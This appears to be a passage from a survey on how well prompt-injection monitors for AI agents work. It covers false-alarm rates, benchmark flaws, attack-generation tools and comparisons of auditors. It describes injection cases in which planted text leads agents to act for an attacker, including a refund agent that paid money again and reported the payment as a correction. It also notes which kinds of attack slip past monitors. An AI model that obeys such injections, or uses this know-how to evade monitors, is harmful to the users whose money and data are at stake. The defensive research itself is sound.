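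A monitor can be tolerable even when few of its alarms are real, provided somebody can check them with little effort. When Google searched the web for injections, it first looked for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove the false positives, according to SecurityWeek. There is much less time for such checks when a monitor has to allow or block a tool call before it runs.

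### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time if the monitor only sends alerts, but it may prevent the user from finishing a task if the monitor blocks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work, lost trust and extra expense among the consequences. It also distinguishes a detector's ability to rank attacks above harmless prompts from its ability to decide what to block. A single score can blur the two, and a detector that ranks prompts quite well may still be unfit for blocking.

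Liu measured how many tasks would be stopped by false alarms. AgentDojo comes with the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 user tasks, so Liu ran those calls without a language model or any injections. This produced 339 tool results that were certain to be harmless. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them, including a message confirming that a password had been updated. Since one flagged result is enough to stop a task, this would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

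Longer runs are more likely to trigger false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results, and its errors are independent, a run with 25 harmless results has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm.

A detector can stop most attacks and still severely reduce an agent's ability to complete harmless tasks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested an off-the-shelf injection detector with a GPT-4o agent. On AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 57.7% to 8.0%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 83.0% to 41.5%. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks to which they added data-stealing attacks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 6.9% of its harmless tasks, down from 51.7%.

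A false positive rate can also be misleading if the harmless examples differ from everyday use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects an earlier false positive rate, which came from sessions that had poisoned memories but leaked no data. The detector raised a false alarm in 39.3% of 4,360 sessions whose memories held only legitimate facts, such as meeting times and project deadlines.

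Shire and Kim tested classifiers on harmless prompts about security, such as a request for help with writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Their best classifier flagged 31% of the prompts they took from public collections and 48% of a set they curated themselves. After they added 419 curated harmless examples to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.1% on the curated set but stayed at 31% on the public prompts. Testing only on the curated set would have missed the remaining false alarms. Raising the threshold doesn't help much, because the classifier gave about a third of all these harmless prompts a score above 0.9.

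### Benchmarks that are too easy

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also asked whether the standard attack benchmarks can still be used to distinguish a good defence from a mediocre one. They used a very simple defence, the Sanitizer, in which a language model receives the user's task and each tool result, then rewrites the result to remove anything that looks like an injection. They used the same Sanitizer prompt for every benchmark.

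| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| τ-bench with added attacks | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, basic and enhanced attacks | 8.3%, 3.8% | 0.3%, 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% |

The paper's abstract describes this as perfect security on all four, but the last row contradicts that. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining 16.3% to the benchmark, which counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success, even if the tool does something harmless. Their broader argument is more convincing. When one prompt reduces attack success on AgentDojo to zero, a near-zero result from a more elaborate monitor doesn't show that the monitor is any better.

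They also found faults in the scoring. Some AgentDojo injections overwrite information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the task becomes impossible whether or not the agent obeys the injection. In another task, the agent must send someone a summary, and the scoring requires exactly one new message in that person's inbox, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails. After they fixed such cases, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

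A bigger problem was that Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, then counted their use as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The benchmark's measure of useful work was no better, because an agent could get full marks by calling every available tool. InjecAgent doesn't measure useful work, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

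Even on a sound benchmark, a detector's performance may be a poor guide to its performance on another. Liu tested 15 detectors on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, tables and code answers. Liu then compared how the detectors ranked on each benchmark using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For recall at a 1% false positive rate, Kendall's τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. It was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which could be due to chance.

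Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo but 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench. The ranking of detectors by false positive rate was more consistent, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. Published results therefore give an operator some indication of which detectors tend to flag harmless tool results, but much less of which ones will catch the most attacks.

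All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Detectors generally do worse against adaptive attacks, so Liu treats the measured detection rates as upper bounds.

### MetaPI: harder tests from ordinary benchmarks

Benchmarks of what agents can do improve faster than benchmarks of their security. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, reached version 3.0 in July 2026 and version 4.0 in August, while AgentDojo still has 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) turns ability tests into injection tests to try to close this gap.

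Their software, MetaPI, first records an agent doing a task normally. A language model then searches the record for text that an outsider could have written, and proposes a harmful goal for an attack placed in that text. MetaPI prepares the injection, puts it into the original environment and runs the agent again. It scores the result by checking for a particular tool call where possible, and uses a language-model judge otherwise.

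Deciding what counts as an injection is the hard part. Wang and colleagues judge this by who owns the text and what that person has a right to decide. A job applicant may describe their own qualifications in a CV, even falsely, but has no authority to tell the recruiter's agent to hire them. A company may change the amount on its own bill, but an unrelated email that changes the amount is an attack. By this rule, a hotel that gives a travel planner a false price on its own page is lying, but not carrying out an injection. Studies that count planted misinformation as an attack use a different definition.

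MetaPI produced 183 attacks from AppWorld (tasks for a personal assistant), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench. In 104 of them, the attacker alters an action the agent would have taken anyway, for example by changing the amount in a payment request. The other 79 add a new action. The table gives results for an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DataSentinel and PromptArmor detect injected text, and spotlighting marks outside text as untrusted.

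| Defence | AppWorld: attack success | AppWorld: harmless tasks | VitaBench: attack success | VitaBench: harmless tasks | Terminal-Bench: attack success | Terminal-Bench: harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 45.9% | 96.0% | 44.4% | 82.2% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% | 20.0% | 92.6% | 37.8% | 77.8% |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% | 77.1% | 43.5% | 92.5% | 28.9% | 73.3% |
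| PromptArmor | 35.4% | 78.0% | 43.5% | 90.5% | 35.6% | 82.2% |
| MELON | 35.4% | 65.1% | 25.9% | 88.5% | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 33.7% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0% |

The MELON paper reported that 0.2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. In a test of eight defences, more than a quarter of attacks got past MELON on every benchmark, and it also prevented the agent from doing a good deal of legitimate work. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent could then do only a third of its AppWorld tasks and none of its Terminal-Bench tasks. Limits on how the test delivered injections to CaMeL also affect its result. Spotlighting, one of the simplest defences, did better than the three detectors on AppWorld and VitaBench. None of the eight defences was strong on both security and useful work.

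The test sets are small, with 45 to 87 attacks per benchmark before Wang and colleagues narrowed them to the cases the defences had in common. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent requests the harmful call, even if the call never runs. Other agent models resisted attacks better without a defence, but attack success on AppWorld stayed above 20% for all of them. Attacks there succeeded more often when they changed an intended action than when they added one. Monitors that look for unusual tool calls may miss these changes, because the user wanted the call and only a detail of it is wrong.

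### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Recall figures from different papers are hard to compare, partly because the papers test against different attacks. Three papers report how often attacks succeed against an undefended GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. The rate is 16.1% in MELON's test, 26.2% in AgentSentry's and 57.7% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues'. MELON's figure is an average over four types of attack, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues used one. Because the undefended rates differ so much, a final attack success rate of 1% doesn't mean the same thing in each paper.

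Researchers also count different things and set their thresholds differently:

| Test | What gets a score | What counts as a positive | How the threshold was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumiMAS | A run | A run with a planted failure | Best F1 on validation data |
| DriftNet | A run | A run the attacker hijacked | 0.5 |
| Liu's comparison | A tool result | A result that contains an injection | 1% false positive rate |
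| CASPIAN | A run | Apparently any attacked run, even if the attack failed | 5% false positive rate |
| BlindGuard | An agent | A compromised agent | The three highest scores |

There is no general way to convert one row into another. PIGuard's false positive rate on AgentDojo is 29.5% counted per tool result and 59.8% counted per task, and calculating the second figure from the first requires the individual results. For a fair comparison, the detectors have to be run on the same cases with the same labels, ideally by people who didn't develop any of them.

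### Blocking the right action in time

Recall measured over whole runs also doesn't show when the alarm came. DriftNet, for instance, has been tested only on complete runs, and by the end of a run the money may already be gone. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can pick out the harmful action and stop it just before it happens.

The researchers used two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, on tasks such as handling orders, reviewing code and managing email. They kept 479 attacks that worked in at least two connected steps while the agent carried on with the user's task, and paired each with a harmless run of the same task. The runs averaged about 60 recorded events and 25 tool calls.

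In one case, an agent had to check a shop's refunds. The response to a legitimate refund contained a planted note claiming that an earlier refund to another customer had bounced. The agent confirmed that the order, amount and payee matched genuine records, then paid the $3,612.59 again. Its report listed the payment as a correction. Nothing in the run looks like a hijack, and the agent was supposed to make payments of this kind.

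Liu and colleagues divided the runs into 3,112 decisions, each a message or tool call that would send something out, make a lasting change or deliver the result. The auditor gets the history up to that point, including any sub-agents' work, and must pass or block the action. The researchers labelled 1,140 actions as ones to block because the injection had caused them and they advanced the attacker's goal.

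The paper's own auditor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), splits the pending action into parts such as the recipient and the amount. For each part, a language model identifies which earlier text supplied the value and which text led the agent to choose it. Ordinary code checks that the quoted passages exist. PAA blocks the action if text an attacker could have written has a serious effect that the user's task doesn't justify, and that text also either steers the agent without authority or conflicts with other evidence. In the refund case, the agent may copy the amount from the note but may not treat the note as a reason to pay again.

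They compared PAA with three existing auditors. One is called ARGUS but has nothing to do with the operating-system monitor of that name.

| Auditor | Auditor's model | Claude Code: recall | Claude Code: false blocks | Codex: recall | Codex: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| ARGUS | Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| VIGIL | Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.4% | 14.1% | 30.7% | 22.6% |
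| PAA | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 14.0% |
| ARGUS | GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| VIGIL | GPT-5.5 | 19.6% | 14.4% | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| AgentDoG | Its own | 40.1% | 40.9% | 31.9% | 27.2% |

ARGUS and VIGIL cannot judge final messages, and the scoring counts these messages as passed, which lowers both systems' recall and false blocks. On tool calls alone, ARGUS does much better at catching attacks. With GPT-5.5 on Codex, it caught 90.4% of attacks and PAA caught 77.3%, but ARGUS also blocked 38.7% of legitimate calls, compared with 14.5% for PAA.

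Liu and colleagues replayed the decisions in order and looked at the first block in each run. With Claude Sonnet 5, the first action PAA blocked served the attack in 87.5% of attacked Claude Code runs and 88.7% of attacked Codex runs, and the block usually came at the earliest opportunity. PAA also interrupted 5% to 7% of the harmless runs it could have interrupted, and withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all harmless runs. If 1 run in 100 were attacked, fewer than one in six interruptions would stop an attack, even at the 5% rate.

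PAA did worst on code review, where its recall ranged from 33% to 78%. Many of the misses were final messages that repeated a claim from a report the attacker had already corrupted. In one group of Codex tasks, most of the apparent false blocks resulted from how the actions were labeled. The user had forbidden the agent to create files, but the task instructions required it to create one. Writing the file was labeled legitimate because no attacker caused it, but PAA often blocked it for breaking the user's rule. Without the 91 affected actions, PAA's false-block rate on Codex falls from 14.0% to 7.6% with GPT-5.5.

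This is the most direct evidence so far that a monitor can find the right moment to intervene in a long run, but it comes from replaying recorded runs, so nobody has seen what the agents would do after a block. PAA's developers also built the benchmark and assigned the labels. They didn't test a simple language-model judge with a single prompt, so the tests cannot separate the benefit of PAA's step-by-step procedure from the effect of its prompts or the amount of computation it uses.

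### When the application changes

A detection rate is measured on a particular version of an application, and applications change constantly. LumiMAS's false positive rate rose to 0.89 after its developers gave the agents one new tool. Detectors that read text can be sensitive to much smaller changes, including the format of a tool's output. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool results and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labelling τ-bench's results as "other" instead of "tool result" raised Sheltron's false positive rate from 4.4% to 85.6%.

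Changing a monitor's underlying model can have a similar effect. When Liu, Han and colleagues switched PAA from Claude Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.5, its false blocks on Claude Code more than tripled, and its recall on Codex fell by 18 percentage points. An operator whose monitor uses an outside provider's model could see such a shift after a model upgrade, without changing anything else in the monitor.

Retraining a detector can change its best threshold. Shire and Kim trained their best classifier five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and chose the threshold with the highest F1 each time. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Performance on the main test hardly changed, but an operator who kept the old threshold after retraining might find that it no longer suits the detector.

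The easiest safeguard is probably to repeat Liu's replay after every change to the tools or the detector. The replay needs ordinary tasks with known tool calls but no attacks, and it shows how many harmless tasks the monitor would now block. Recall is harder to keep up to date, because each new measurement needs new attacks.
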